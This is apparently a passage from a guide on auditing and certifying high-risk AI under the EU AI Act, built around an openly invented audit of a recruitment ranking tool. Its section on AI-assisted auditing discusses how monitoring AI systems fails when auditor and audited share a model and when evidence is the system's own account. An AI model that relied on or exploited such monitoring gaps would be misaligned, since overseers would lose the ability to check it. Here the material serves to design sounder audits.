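The following evidence is invented, but it shows how an auditor could judge two of the human oversight criteria for the ranking tool.

One criterion requires that a recruiter can switch off the ranking and keep working with the full list. The provider submits a screen recording that shows 214 applications both before and after the ranking is switched off. The auditor then logs in to version 4.2 with an ordinary recruiter's account and switches off the ranking for a vacancy of her own choice, which has 131 applications. All 131 remain, now in order of arrival, and she can open each one and invite the applicant, so the tool meets this criterion.

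Another criterion requires a recruiter's decision to replace the ranking in every later step. The provider's procedure manual requires its developers to give the recruiter's order priority everywhere. According to its test report, the provider traced ten applicants through the shortlist, report and export and got correct results for all of them. The auditor repeats the trace in the test environment with ten other applicants and also finds no mistakes.

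She then requests the live system's log for September. Across the 40 employers, the tool exported 4,120 applicants whom recruiters had moved up or down. In 371 cases, or 9 per cent, the export contained the tool's original position instead of the recruiter's. All 371 exports came after a nightly recalculation, which the tool performs whenever a new application arrives for a vacancy. No new applications arrived in the test environment, so the trace could not have revealed the fault. Even in the live system, a random trace of ten applicants would have missed a fault this common about four times in ten.

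The provider could object that the criterion names a trace as its evidence and that the trace was clean. ForHumanity allows the certification body to change the method if the new one gives more assurance, though, and a month of logs clearly does. The criterion also covers "every later step", which includes an export on the following day. The auditor might write up the nonconformity, meaning her finding that the tool does not meet the criterion, as follows:

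| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | A recruiter's decision shall replace the ranking in every later step (Article 14(4)(d)) |
| Target | Version 4.2, default settings, export to personnel software |
| Evidence in favour | Procedure manual; provider's trace of ten applicants; auditor's trace of ten others |
| Evidence against | Live log for 1 to 30 September: 371 of 4,120 exports lost the recruiter's decision |
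| Finding | Not compliant |
| Effect | Employers may have invited or rejected people on the basis of a ranking that a recruiter had corrected |
| Cause | Not established. All 371 cases followed a nightly recalculation |
| Needed to close the finding | A corrected version; a trace that includes new applications and a nightly recalculation; two weeks of live logs without a lost decision |

The entry on the cause is tentative because the log contains the time of each error but no explanation. The last entry lists the evidence the provider needs to bring. The auditor leaves the repair to the provider's engineers because, if she designed it, she would later have to judge her own work.

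The case also shows a weakness in the criterion, since a provider with a faulty tool could pass the prescribed trace. Under the manual, a certification body or a company can ask ForHumanity to amend or suspend a criterion, and any change it grants lasts a year unless ForHumanity extends it. Here the auditor should ask for a trace that runs overnight.

### From the finding to the report

ForHumanity does not certify partial compliance, so the lost decisions alone are enough to deny the provider a certificate. At the closing meeting, the certification body presents its report and issues the certificate or a letter of non-compliance. The manual has no procedure for fixing problems between the audit and the decision, so the contract should include one.

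Other certifiers have such a procedure. TÜV Rheinland's general terms for certification (2024) provide for a follow-up audit or new documents, depending on the nonconformity. The follow-up covers only the requirements that the company failed, and the certifier refuses the certificate if the company cannot show conformity by the time of the decision. Limiting the follow-up this way keeps costs down and works well for a missing signature, but it is risky for software, because repairing one function can break another. The provider of the ranking tool would have to change how the list stores its order, which could easily affect what happens when a recruiter switches the ranking off. The auditor should retest both functions and briefly check the others, and the certificate should name the repaired version instead of version 4.2.

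The certification report comes in a private version for the company and a public one. ForHumanity requires it to cover, among other things:

- the scope, and any departures from the plan;
- the software and hardware versions inspected, including those of third parties;
- the dates of the inspections;
- the documents that the certification body will keep as evidence;
- any deficiencies that prevent certification;
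- the decision, its duration and a process for resolving disputes.

How much of the audit the public can read depends on the applicable law. The AI Act has no rule on publishing a voluntary audit, so the public version could be very short. A useful one would at least include the system's version, settings and intended use, and the parts the auditor did not examine. These four items would not help an attacker much, though the provider has good reasons to keep the details of security tests private.

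The certification body keeps the report for seven years unless the law requires otherwise. The provider must keep its own documentation for ten years, so a provider that cites the audit in its technical file should not rely on the auditor's copy.

A failed audit can have legal consequences even if the report stays private. Once the high-risk requirements apply, Article 20 will require a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to consider non-compliant. The 371 lost decisions would be such a reason. Some providers may avoid audits to escape this duty, which is an argument for making audits a condition of purchase.

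### Validity, warning and withdrawal

A ForHumanity certificate is valid for 12 months unless the law sets another period, whereas a notified body's certificate for a biometric system can last four years. If ForHumanity changes its criteria during the year, a certified company has until its next annual audit to adapt.

During those 12 months, the certification body can issue a written warning that states the expected remedy and a deadline. Grounds for a warning include misuse of the certification mark, missing evidence, a lapse in monitoring and failure to maintain the agreed thresholds. The body can also withdraw the certificate, on grounds that include regulatory action, a successful lawsuit over the system and fraud.

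Five grounds can lead to either a warning or withdrawal of certification: missing evidence, poor monitoring, missed thresholds, drift from the original purpose, and a data breach. The certification body chooses between the two at its own discretion. Some flexibility is sensible because a breach may affect two people or two million. But the body also wants to be hired again next year, and a written rule for serious cases would make it easier to be strict.

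Notified bodies have a more formal procedure. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that a notified body that finds a certified system no longer compliant may suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. ForHumanity's appeals process deals with the wording of criteria, so a company that disputes a finding depends on the process described in its report. The manual also has no rule for telling customers about a withdrawal. The auditor sends the provider a letter, and the 40 employers might never hear of the withdrawal.

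### When the system changes

Only a "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment under the AI Act. Under the definition Serban and colleagues quote, the provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the original assessment, and the change must either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose. A system that keeps learning after its sale therefore needs no new assessment for changes that the provider determined beforehand and described in the technical documentation.

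ForHumanity uses a different test, under which a certificate needs updating after a significant change in the system's scope, nature, context or purpose. The manual's examples include a takeover of the company, a complaint and an intervention by a regulator. The two tests can give different results for the ranking tool.

| Change | Substantial modification under the Act? | Effect on a ForHumanity certificate |
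|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within limits described in the original technical file | No | None, as long as the tool stays within its agreed thresholds |
| An unplanned switch to a different language model | Yes, if it affects compliance | Probably needs updating |
| Use of the tool to select employees for dismissal | Yes, because the purpose changes, unless the original assessment covered it | Needs updating |
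| Sale of the company to a competitor | No | May need updating |

The exemption for planned changes gives providers a reason to describe their plans vaguely, since "the model will be retrained regularly" could cover almost anything. An auditor should accept a plan only if it specifies the source of the new data, the frequency of retraining, the tests before each release and the results that would stop a release. For the ranking tool, a release could stop if the new version missed the pass marks set for the original.

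The definition refers to changes that affect compliance and does not limit these to changes for the worse. Read literally, it could include repairs such as correcting the export fault, which makes a non-compliant tool compliant. An authority would probably reject that reading, since it would penalise providers for fixing mistakes. A careful provider should still record why it considered the repair minor.

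Someone also has to decide which changes require a new assessment. A provider with a certificate from a notified body must report any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. According to SpringLex's copy of Annex VII, the notified body then chooses between a new assessment and a supplement to the certificate. Providers that use internal control make this decision alone. The ForHumanity manual likewise requires the company to recognise for itself when it needs recertification. A contract can improve on this by requiring the provider to send the auditor its list of changes before each release. An employer that makes a substantial modification itself, perhaps by retraining the tool on its own past hires, takes on the duties of a provider and can no longer rely on the original certificate.

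An annual audit still leaves many releases unchecked. In January, the standards organisation ETSI (2026) published CABCA, a method for continuous and partly automated assessment, as a technical specification. It said then that traditional audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that keep changing. The specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (ETSI, 2026), calls for a new assessment whenever the provider deploys a new model, at set intervals during operation, and after events such as a drop in performance or a shift in the data. An outside certification body can receive the results through a direct connection and maintain a "living certificate" that it renews or revokes as the data come in.

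Continuous assessment could have caught the lost decisions within a day, but only if someone had thought to measure how many of the recruiters' changes survive in the export. Under the specification, the provider defines the scope and metrics and runs the measurements, so the assessment misses whatever the provider overlooks. The provider is also liable for the integrity of the evidence, while the certification body is liable for applying the decision rules correctly. An auditor should still visit occasionally and recalculate some results from the raw logs, because a faulty measuring program would otherwise keep reporting perfect results.

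Automatic revocation must also allow for sampling error. Suppose that the ranking tool's true accuracy is 86 per cent, the minimum is 85 per cent, and the software checks 1,000 fresh applications every week. The measured accuracy would fall below the minimum by chance about once in six weeks. ETSI requires providers to identify such uncertainty and recommends that they quantify it. A sensible scheme would respond to one result below the minimum with a larger test, and revoke the certificate only if the tool also failed that test.

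### How audits go wrong

The easiest way for a provider to pass is to narrow the audit's scope. If the auditor of the ranking tool had let the provider exclude the export, she would have found no violation, because recruiters' decisions disappeared only in the export. Even when the scope is honest, a buyer who doesn't read it can be misled. For example, an employer that changes the weight the certified tool gives to work experience is using it in a way that nobody has audited.

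Another common problem is that the company selects the evidence. A provider asked for three customers' logs will naturally think of its three most satisfied customers. Random selection removes this bias but may still miss a rare fault. If the fault affected only four of the 40 employers, a random choice of three would miss all four about 72 per cent of the time. Logs are easy to search, so the auditor should ask for all of them and sample only the evidence that people have to read. She also needs to know that the logs are complete. If the provider charges employers per application, she can compare the number of applications in the logs with the number on its invoices, which the provider has little reason to understate.

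Companies sometimes write documents just for the audit. A procedure manual dated January may have a file history that begins the week before the opening meeting. This doesn't prove bad faith, as many small firms work sensibly for years before writing anything down, but the manual doesn't show how the firm worked before then. The auditor can ask a developer who was not involved in preparing for the audit how the last release went.

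The version in use may also differ from the version that passed. A provider might release version 4.3 between the last test and the certificate, or try out a new model on a tenth of its customers while the auditor examines the old one. A supplier can replace the language model behind the tool without changing the tool's version number. If the provider holds the model files, the auditor can easily check for changes using a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. She records the fingerprint of the model she tested and can compare it at any time with the fingerprint the provider's servers report for the model they are running, without seeing the parameters. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, she has to rely on the supplier's version number and on repeating a fixed set of test applications to see whether the scores have changed.

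## Choosing the auditor: competence and independence

The auditor of the ranking tool found the lost decisions only because she asked for a month of live logs after two clean traces. A less experienced auditor, or one anxious to keep the client, could have stopped at the traces and issued the certificate. Before signing a contract, a provider or employer should therefore check whether an auditor can recognise weak evidence and is independent enough to reject it.

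Almost anyone can offer an AI audit. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and reports that hundreds of UK firms sell AI assurance services, many of which also develop AI. BSI sells certification itself, so it has a commercial interest in this warning. But buyers still need a way to tell auditors apart, and the available credentials prove quite different things.

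### What each credential proves

ForHumanity certifies individuals. Candidates take its online foundation course and at least one specialised course, such as the one on the AI Act. Each recorded lecture comes with a quiz, typically of ten questions. Candidates who score 70 per cent on all the quizzes may sit a supervised, closed-book examination, which ForHumanity offers on most Fridays. Those who pass become ForHumanity Certified Auditors and must follow a code of ethics and keep up with changes in the criteria and the law.

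This examination can show that someone knows the criteria and the audit rules, but it is a weaker test of whether they would doubt a clean trace of ten applicants. The 2023 manual does not list a degree or supervised practice as a requirement, though ForHumanity "can imagine" adding both. Supervised practice would probably be more useful, because auditors learn where company records go wrong mainly by reading many of them.

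To accredit a certifier, a national accreditation body checks the organisation against an international standard and confirms that it is competent and impartial for a specific task. Accreditation for certifying toys therefore does not show that a firm is competent to certify AI. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, the standard depends on the work: ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products, ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection.

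For assessments under Annex VII, the association of European accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, because the assessor examines a system's technical documentation as well as the provider's quality management. This preference is not legally binding. Some product laws in Annex I let manufacturers use a procedure based on full quality assurance. For several of these, the association prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, but it also requires auditors to know enough about the product, and not only about management systems, to make professional judgements about it.

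ISO/IEC 42006:2025 applies to bodies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. BSI describes it as dedicated to "AI system certification", which is misleading because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company manages its AI work, such as who is responsible for risks and how staff handle complaints. The provider of the ranking tool could hold a certificate from an accredited certifier even if the tool still lost recruiters' decisions every night.

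Of these credentials, only designation as a notified body, under Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act, gives an assessor a legal role. The assessor applies to a national notifying authority, normally with an accreditation certificate. According to SpringLex, an assessor without a certificate can instead submit documents showing that it meets the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31. Under Article 32, an assessor that meets the relevant harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

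| Credential | Holder | Basis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | A person | Quizzes and a closed-book examination | Practical skill, and the quality of the firm |
| ISO/IEC 17065 accreditation | A product certifier | Assessment by a national accreditation body | Competence outside the stated scope |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 accreditation, with ISO/IEC 42006 | A certifier of AI management systems | Assessment by a national accreditation body | Ability to judge a particular AI system |
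| Designation under the AI Act | A notified body | Review by a national authority | Competence for types of AI outside the designation |

A firm that certifies under ForHumanity's schemes needs a licence and certified auditors on its staff. It needs accreditation only "as applicable" in its country, so a buyer should ask for the accreditation certificate and read its scope.

A buyer can learn more from asking an auditor a few questions than from reading the auditor's certificates. The buyer could ask whether a tool that gets 860 out of 1,000 applications right has met a pass mark of 85 per cent. A competent auditor will want to know how the scheme treats uncertainty before answering. The buyer could also ask how many certificates the firm refused last year, and request an old nonconformity report with the names removed. The contract should name the people who will do the work, because a firm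 can use its best expert to win a client and then assign the audit to a beginner.

### How many notified bodies there are

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act as of December 2026 is uncertain. The authoritative source is the Commission's list, which must include each body's identification number and permitted activities (European Commission, *Article 35*). The list appears in a database called NANDO, according to the Dutch Accreditation Council's rules for organisations seeking to become notified bodies (RvA, *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen*, 2025). *Notification*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the notification procedure but gives no count.

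Company announcements are a poor substitute for the Commission's list of notified bodies. In March, the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric systems under the Act and called itself "authorized to conduct conformity assessment". Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" for the same three kinds of system: remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The Dutch council granted both accreditations. But according to the Bundesnetzagentur, only notified bodies may carry out these assessments, and accreditation alone does not make a firm a notified body. The announcements therefore do not show that the Commission's list has any entries, although either firm may have been designated since.

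The Bundesnetzagentur writes in its official explanation that a notified body must be involved if an AI system is high-risk, but this is wrong for the seven areas of Annex III that use internal control.

Designation of notified bodies has been slow. In May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that legislators had left the almost two years available for setting up national procedures "largely unused". It warned that its members might need entirely new designations for AI. A shortage would affect providers of biometric systems most, because for now they have no alternative to using a notified body.

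Faster approval can also let in auditors who lack AI expertise. In a position paper on the Omnibus proposal, BSI (2026) argued that the single application for the AI Act and a product law must not override the AI Act's own requirements, and pointed out that under Annex VII a notified body is expected to carry out adequate tests itself. BSI would benefit from high barriers for competitors, but its point is sound, because a body can have decades of experience with pressure equipment and still have nobody who can test a face recognition system. The Commission's proposal (as published on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments) included plans for guidelines on assessors' competences.

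### The independence rules

ForHumanity separates auditing from "pre-audit" work, helping a company prepare for an audit. A firm may do both, but not for the same client within 12 months. An auditor may not advise a client during the audit or provide it any other service, and may accept only reasonable audit fees from it. ForHumanity can choose which audit reports and supporting working papers to inspect.

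The 12-month limit is too short for some work. If a consultant designs the ranking tool's risk procedure in January 2027, she could audit her own design in February 2028. Another part of the manual says that a firm "shall not be the auditor" for a client it has advised, with no time limit, but the licensing rules repeat the 12 months. A better rule would bar the consultant for as long as the provider uses her work.

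ForHumanity's manual also forbids firms to "regularly guide clients to each other excessively". Without this rule, two firms could evade the ban by each advising the clients that the other audits. But the manual does not define "excessively", so inspectors could disagree about the same pair of firms. A limit on the share of a firm's audit clients who come from any one adviser would be easier to check.

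The Act's preamble requires notified bodies to be independent and competent, with no conflicts of interest and with suitable cybersecurity (DATUREX, *Recital 126*). Article 31 contains the detailed rules.

| Subject | ForHumanity's 2023 manual | Article 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the audited company | None within 12 months | None that might conflict with independent judgement, with no fixed period |
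| Unrelated services to that company | None | Not banned unless they create a conflict |
| Helping other companies prepare | Allowed | Restricted, because assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk systems |
| The provider's competitors | No specific rule in the section on independence | The body must be independent of them |
| Mutual referrals | Not "excessively" | No specific rule |

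ForHumanity's rules are stricter about money from the audited company, while Article 31 is stricter about an assessor's other ties to the industry. A private contract could combine the two, for example by banning all other services to the provider for three years and requiring the auditor to disclose any work for the provider's competitors.

### Who pays, and who profits from the scheme

An auditor who follows all these rules is still paid by the company she audits. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticized the AI Act's official assessors on the same grounds, because these assessors also have contracts with providers.

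ForHumanity replies by pointing to financial audit, where companies also pay their auditors. In its view, that system works because auditors apply uniform public rules, are themselves supervised and bear the risk of giving a false assurance. ForHumanity takes its idea of independence from the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but its ban on other services is stricter. The Act forbids only certain services and lets the client's audit committee approve others, such as tax advice.

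The comparison with financial auditing is weaker than it looks. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts do not choose who checks them. A public board also inspects the audit firms. Perhaps most importantly, a listed company must have an auditor, even if it replaces a strict one, whereas a provider of hiring software can drop the audit. Liability may also deter an AI auditor less, because an applicant rejected by the software has no contract with the auditor and may never see the audit report.

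Some of these protections are easy to copy. The provider's board, rather than the team that built the tool, could choose the auditor and pay her whole fee before she reaches her decision. It would be better still if the 40 employers that use the ranking tool shared the cost and chose the auditor together. They would want to know about the lost decisions, but they might be reluctant to hear that they had rejected the wrong people.

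Competition for clients adds to the pressure, since a provider can shop around for a lenient certifier. Accreditation partly addresses this, because the accreditor faces no competition. According to Jacobs and colleagues, each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that also monitors the certifiers it has accredited. A certifier that attracted clients by being lenient would risk losing its accreditation, but only if the accreditor checked the files that revealed the leniency. Publishing each certifier's refusal rate would help the accreditor decide which certifiers to examine.

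ForHumanity, the scheme owner, also has a financial interest. It charges licence fees when its licensees receive revenue from clients, so it presumably earns more when companies buy more audits. Suppose a certification body earns €2 million a year from these audits and pays a tenth of it in fees. Suspending that body for careless work would cost ForHumanity €200,000 a year. The rule that companies must hold several certificates at once also brings in more fees, though it may be justified on legal grounds.

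In its defence, ForHumanity is a non-profit and gives all licensees the same non-negotiable terms, so a large audit firm cannot bargain for special treatment. It also has a long-term interest in a trustworthy certificate. But the temptation to overlook a bad audit is immediate, while damage to the scheme's reputation could take years to appear. A flat annual fee would reduce that temptation, and an outside body could inspect the working papers.

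ForHumanity writes the criteria, trains the auditors, examines them and licenses their employers. It says that shared training makes audits more uniform, which is probably true, but shared training also spreads the same mistakes to every auditor. If the final criteria kept the draft's error about inferring workers' emotions, the course would presumably teach it and candidates might earn marks for repeating it. Under ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people, a certification body must manage the threat to impartiality that arises when one organisation both trains and certifies.

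BSI has a similar mixture of roles. It publishes the standard for AI management systems, brought together British experts to work on ISO/IEC 42006, and certifies companies. But BSI had to get its accreditation under the AI Act from another organisation, the Dutch council. ForHumanity also expects national accreditation bodies to supervise its certifiers. Where this outside check actually happens, it is the best reply to the objection, though it tests whether an auditor is competent to apply the criteria and does not approve the scheme itself.

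### Why a certificate can coexist with harm

A provider may meet every visible requirement and still do little to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* to show how this can be rational.

The model has a vendor, a customer and a regulator. The vendor first decides how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer adopts the system if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement. After adoption the customer can monitor the system, but the evidence is worth less if switching to another product is expensive. The regulator imposes penalties based on the evidence available:

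expected penalty = size of penalty × probability of harm × (p + Δ)

Here p is the probability that the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring produce usable evidence, and Δ is the additional exposure from independent audits. Being more open than the minimum costs the vendor money and makes penalties more likely, so the vendor stops at the minimum. If the chance of detection is low, the vendor also spends less on preventing harm than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance.

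In their numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing to prevent it.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit exposure (Δ) | Prevention effort | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Cheaper to switch, no independent audit | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Cheaper to switch, independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

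The last row differs from the first in two ways, but the change in the audit alone explains the different result, because with these numbers the formulas give full prevention at any switching cost once Δ reaches about 0.42.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. Burnat and Davidson set most of the parameters to 1. They assume that each unit of effort reduces the probability of harm by the same amount, that costs rise with the square of effort, and that the vendor correctly predicts how much the customer will monitor. Most importantly for choosing an auditor, they treat the strength of independent audits as given, so the model cannot show whether an auditor chosen and paid by the vendor would provide any independent scrutiny.

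Buyers should ask who receives the audit report as well as who wrote it. In this model, if the report stays confidential, a private certificate is only part of the minimum that customers demand, and the provider has no reason to do more. The contract can instead require the auditor to send serious findings to every employer that uses the tool. The provider then cannot suppress the evidence, and customers or authorities can act on it.

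### When AI does part of the audit

Assessors have started to use AI themselves. *AI for conformity assessments*, from RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs, reports on a November 2026 panel in Barcelona about the use of AI by notified bodies and makers of healthcare products. An auditor of the ranking tool might have a language model read thousands of applications and flag suspicious rankings. But if the tool runs on the same model, both could overlook the same qualified applicants.

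Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. One concerns who controls the auditor and another how well the evidence resists tampering:

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | The AI system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Logs that the system cannot alter but its provider can |
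| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Records that reveal any later tampering |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Records protected against fabrication from the start |

The remaining scale measures how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, including the underlying model, training data, tools and hosting. An audit scores 0 if its AI uses the same model as the audited system, and 3 if a human repeats the important checks. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its scores on the three scales.

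Ghanem and Al-Bander designed this scale for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and they think a program that scores applications for a human decision-maker needs only a conventional audit. The grades are still useful for the ranking tool. The provider paid an outside auditor (2) and she checked the evidence herself (3), but the logs came from the provider's servers (1). The overall grade is the lowest of the three, 1, so a more independent auditor would not raise it. Comparing the logs with the provider's invoices would make the logs more credible, although the scale has no grade for this.

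The mathematics explains why adding more AI auditors may not help. If the audited system and the auditing AI each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then:

probability that both miss it = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each misses 20 per cent of faults (p = 0.2), both miss the same fault in 4 per cent of cases when their mistakes are unrelated, 12 per cent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 per cent when they always fail together, in which case the auditing AI adds nothing. For n auditing AIs with the same correlation ρ between each pair, the equivalent number of independent auditors is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditing AIs are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two.

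Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit would surface only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see if a human team worked with a second AI from the same model family and relied on the provider's logs. They assume that 90 per cent of the auditing AI's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system, and that the internal team reports a problem with probability 0.6. They also assume that companies truthfully disclose which models they use, that the parties do not secretly collude, and that nobody has compromised the hardware and outside witnesses that protect the records. An auditor may not know whether any of these assumptions hold, especially if a supplier will not say which model its product runs on.

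Human checks are not completely independent of AI checks, because people and AI may find the same cases difficult. A recruiter and a language model could both misread an unusual foreign diploma. An auditor who uses AI should repeat some of the checks by hand and include applications the AI did not flag, since checking only the flagged ones would not reveal what the AI had missed.

Tamper-proof records can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a check of published web pages in which 298 pages had changed but 294 had kept the same length. A program that compared only lengths would have missed nearly all the changes, however securely it stored the results. They propose noting in each important record whether its collection finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what was left out and why. For the ranking tool's September log, this would mean recording that it covers all 40 employers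 and every day of the month, or naming any that are missing.

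## Testing the criteria before relying on them

A competent and independent auditor can still certify a bad product if the criteria are poor. The ranking tool, for example, passed the prescribed trace of ten applicants even though it was losing recruiters' decisions. A scheme owner should look for such weaknesses before anyone pays for a certificate, and can use four tests to do so.

| Test | Method | What it leaves open |
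|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare the criteria with the Act, phrase by phrase | Whether auditors can apply the criteria |
| Trial audit | Apply the criteria to a real system | Whether the verdict is right |
| Agreement | Let several auditors judge the same system separately | Whether they all make the same mistake |
| Planted defects | Hide known faults in a system and count how many the auditors find | Whether they would find other kinds of fault |

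No private scheme for the AI Act appears to have published results for all four.

### Coverage of the legal text

For this test, someone else repeats the drafter's search for duties that no criterion covers, because a person who has missed a phrase once will probably miss it again.

Measured coverage of the Act depends on how finely the reviewer divides it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* counted whole articles. Ten of the 12 tools it reviewed covered the banned practices in Article 5, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which account for most of an auditor's work.

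Counting articles is a coarse measure, though. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, TERE4AI, that splits the Act into single obligations, permissions and exemptions. It split Article 10(2) alone into ten of these, two of them about bias in the data. A scheme with one good criterion on bias could count as covering Article 10(2) while missing the eight that aren't about bias.

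A second reviewer's list can be used to estimate how many duties both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer lists 40 duties and another lists 36, with 32 on both lists. The second reviewer has found 80 per cent of the first one's duties. If she found 80 per cent of all the duties, there are 45 in total. The two lists together contain 44, so about one is probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers overlook the same difficult phrases, which is quite likely with wording such as "remain aware".

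Asking experts whether finished criteria look complete is a poor way to test them. In the TERE4AI study, experts saw each requirement next to the legal text it cited and rated nearly all the requirements complete. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues point out that an obligation the tool had failed to cite could not lower a score.

### Trial audits of real systems

A trial audit shows whether the evidence exists, how long the work takes and where the auditor gets stuck. Such trials are rare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI within larger systems, found that over 66 per cent of the audits were only concepts or proposals. Most had no external auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification.

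*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) describes the most detailed trial of a private catalogue. The researchers applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a riot and changes the plot according to the viewer's facial expression. The software uses an open-source program called EmoPy. They rated the need for protection as medium in four of the catalogue's six dimensions and examined two of these, reliability and fairness.

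They judged that reliability could be certified if the testing and documentation were improved. They found that fairness needed significant further work before it could be certified, because the developers had not defined fairness metrics or the groups to compare.

The researchers had to guess a good deal during the trial because development of EmoPy had stopped. The lead developer answered questions, but some details had become unclear over the years. The researchers treated articles and videos, including a TED talk, as the system's documentation. They also assumed that the installation used EmoPy's standard model and recognised anger, fear, calm and surprise. In an ordinary audit, the provider could have supplied missing records or corrected faults, but here nobody could.

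The trial is therefore more useful as a test of the catalogue than as a judgement on the software. The researchers found that some questions nearly repeated others and that the catalogue gave little guidance on how to answer them. The catalogue also covered only documentation, not the code itself.

### The follow-up: certifying one's own system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt EmoPy's model because they could not get EmoPy repaired, and then improved it. They report that the rebuilt model was right about 54 per cent of the time but had a confidence of only about 27 per cent. A model that could not tell the four emotions apart would have a confidence of 25 per cent.

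The accuracy figure had hidden this problem. In the first trial, which relied on documents, the researchers had concluded that the system performed well enough within its scope. However, the original model may not have had the same fault, because it had more than 15,000 adjustable parameters and the rebuilt one had about 1,700.

For the improved model, the researchers added training images, enlarged the network and labelled the images by sex, race and age group. Accuracy on test images rose to 68 per cent, above their minimum of 60 per cent, which they do not justify. The model's confidence rose to 79 per cent, which they counted as a gain in reliability. But if 79 per cent is the average for all predictions, confidence now exceeds accuracy by about 11 points. This is also a fault, because a user who relied on the confidence figure would trust the model too much.

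Accuracy was above 68 per cent for people under 70 but 46 per cent for those aged 70 or over. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training images of older people, and noted that this group was not the installation's main audience. They passed the model on fairness but warned that providers would have to solve the problem before certifying it for other uses.

That decision may be reasonable for an art installation, but the researchers were judging a model they had built, and they called the gaps between groups "acceptable" without stating a limit. An independent auditor using the same catalogue could have refused the certificate. The follow-up is good evidence that a catalogue helps developers find faults, but much weaker evidence that it leads to a sound verdict.

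### Trials without a verdict

Forster and colleagues tried out the CertAInty scheme on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. They chose 50 of the scheme's 95 technical methods for testing, partly because of running time and computing costs. In *certAInty*, a project poster, Denzel, Forster and colleagues add autonomous driving as a third use and say the workflow "has been validated" in all three.

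Neither publication reports how many objectives any of the systems met, or whether any would have earned a certificate. The trials therefore show that the methods can be applied to real software, but not that the criteria lead to the right decision.

The mapping from LIST and RISE has a similar gap. Buscemi and colleagues filled in the mapping for software at Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some of the 43 entries describe finished work, such as tests with simulated attacks and heavy network traffic. But about a third are instructions, including all nine on technical documentation and record-keeping. For example, one is an instruction to record where the company's data came from, with no indication of whether the company has done so.

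No entry reports a failed check. A careless company could fill in much of the same table, because an entry that says to keep records can be written for a company that has none. The case shows that someone can fill in the mapping for a real product, but not that the mapping distinguishes good systems from bad ones. To test that, the researchers would have to apply it to a second system with known faults and see whether the results differed.

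### Sandbox pilots and issued certificates

Regulatory sandboxes, in which a public authority helps companies develop and test AI systems before sale, could provide better evidence. According to *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), every member state must have at least one by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned.

Spain has finished Europe's first AI sandbox. It began with 12 high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and 11 completed it. In *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox (2026)*, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service describes three phases: training, adapting the systems, and verifying compliance.

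The participants used a checklist for each of 12 requirements, such as human oversight, data and cybersecurity. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) explains that a company rates how far it has documented and implemented each suggested measure. The company can also propose its own measures for the authorities to accept or reject, which is a sensible way to find gaps in the guides.

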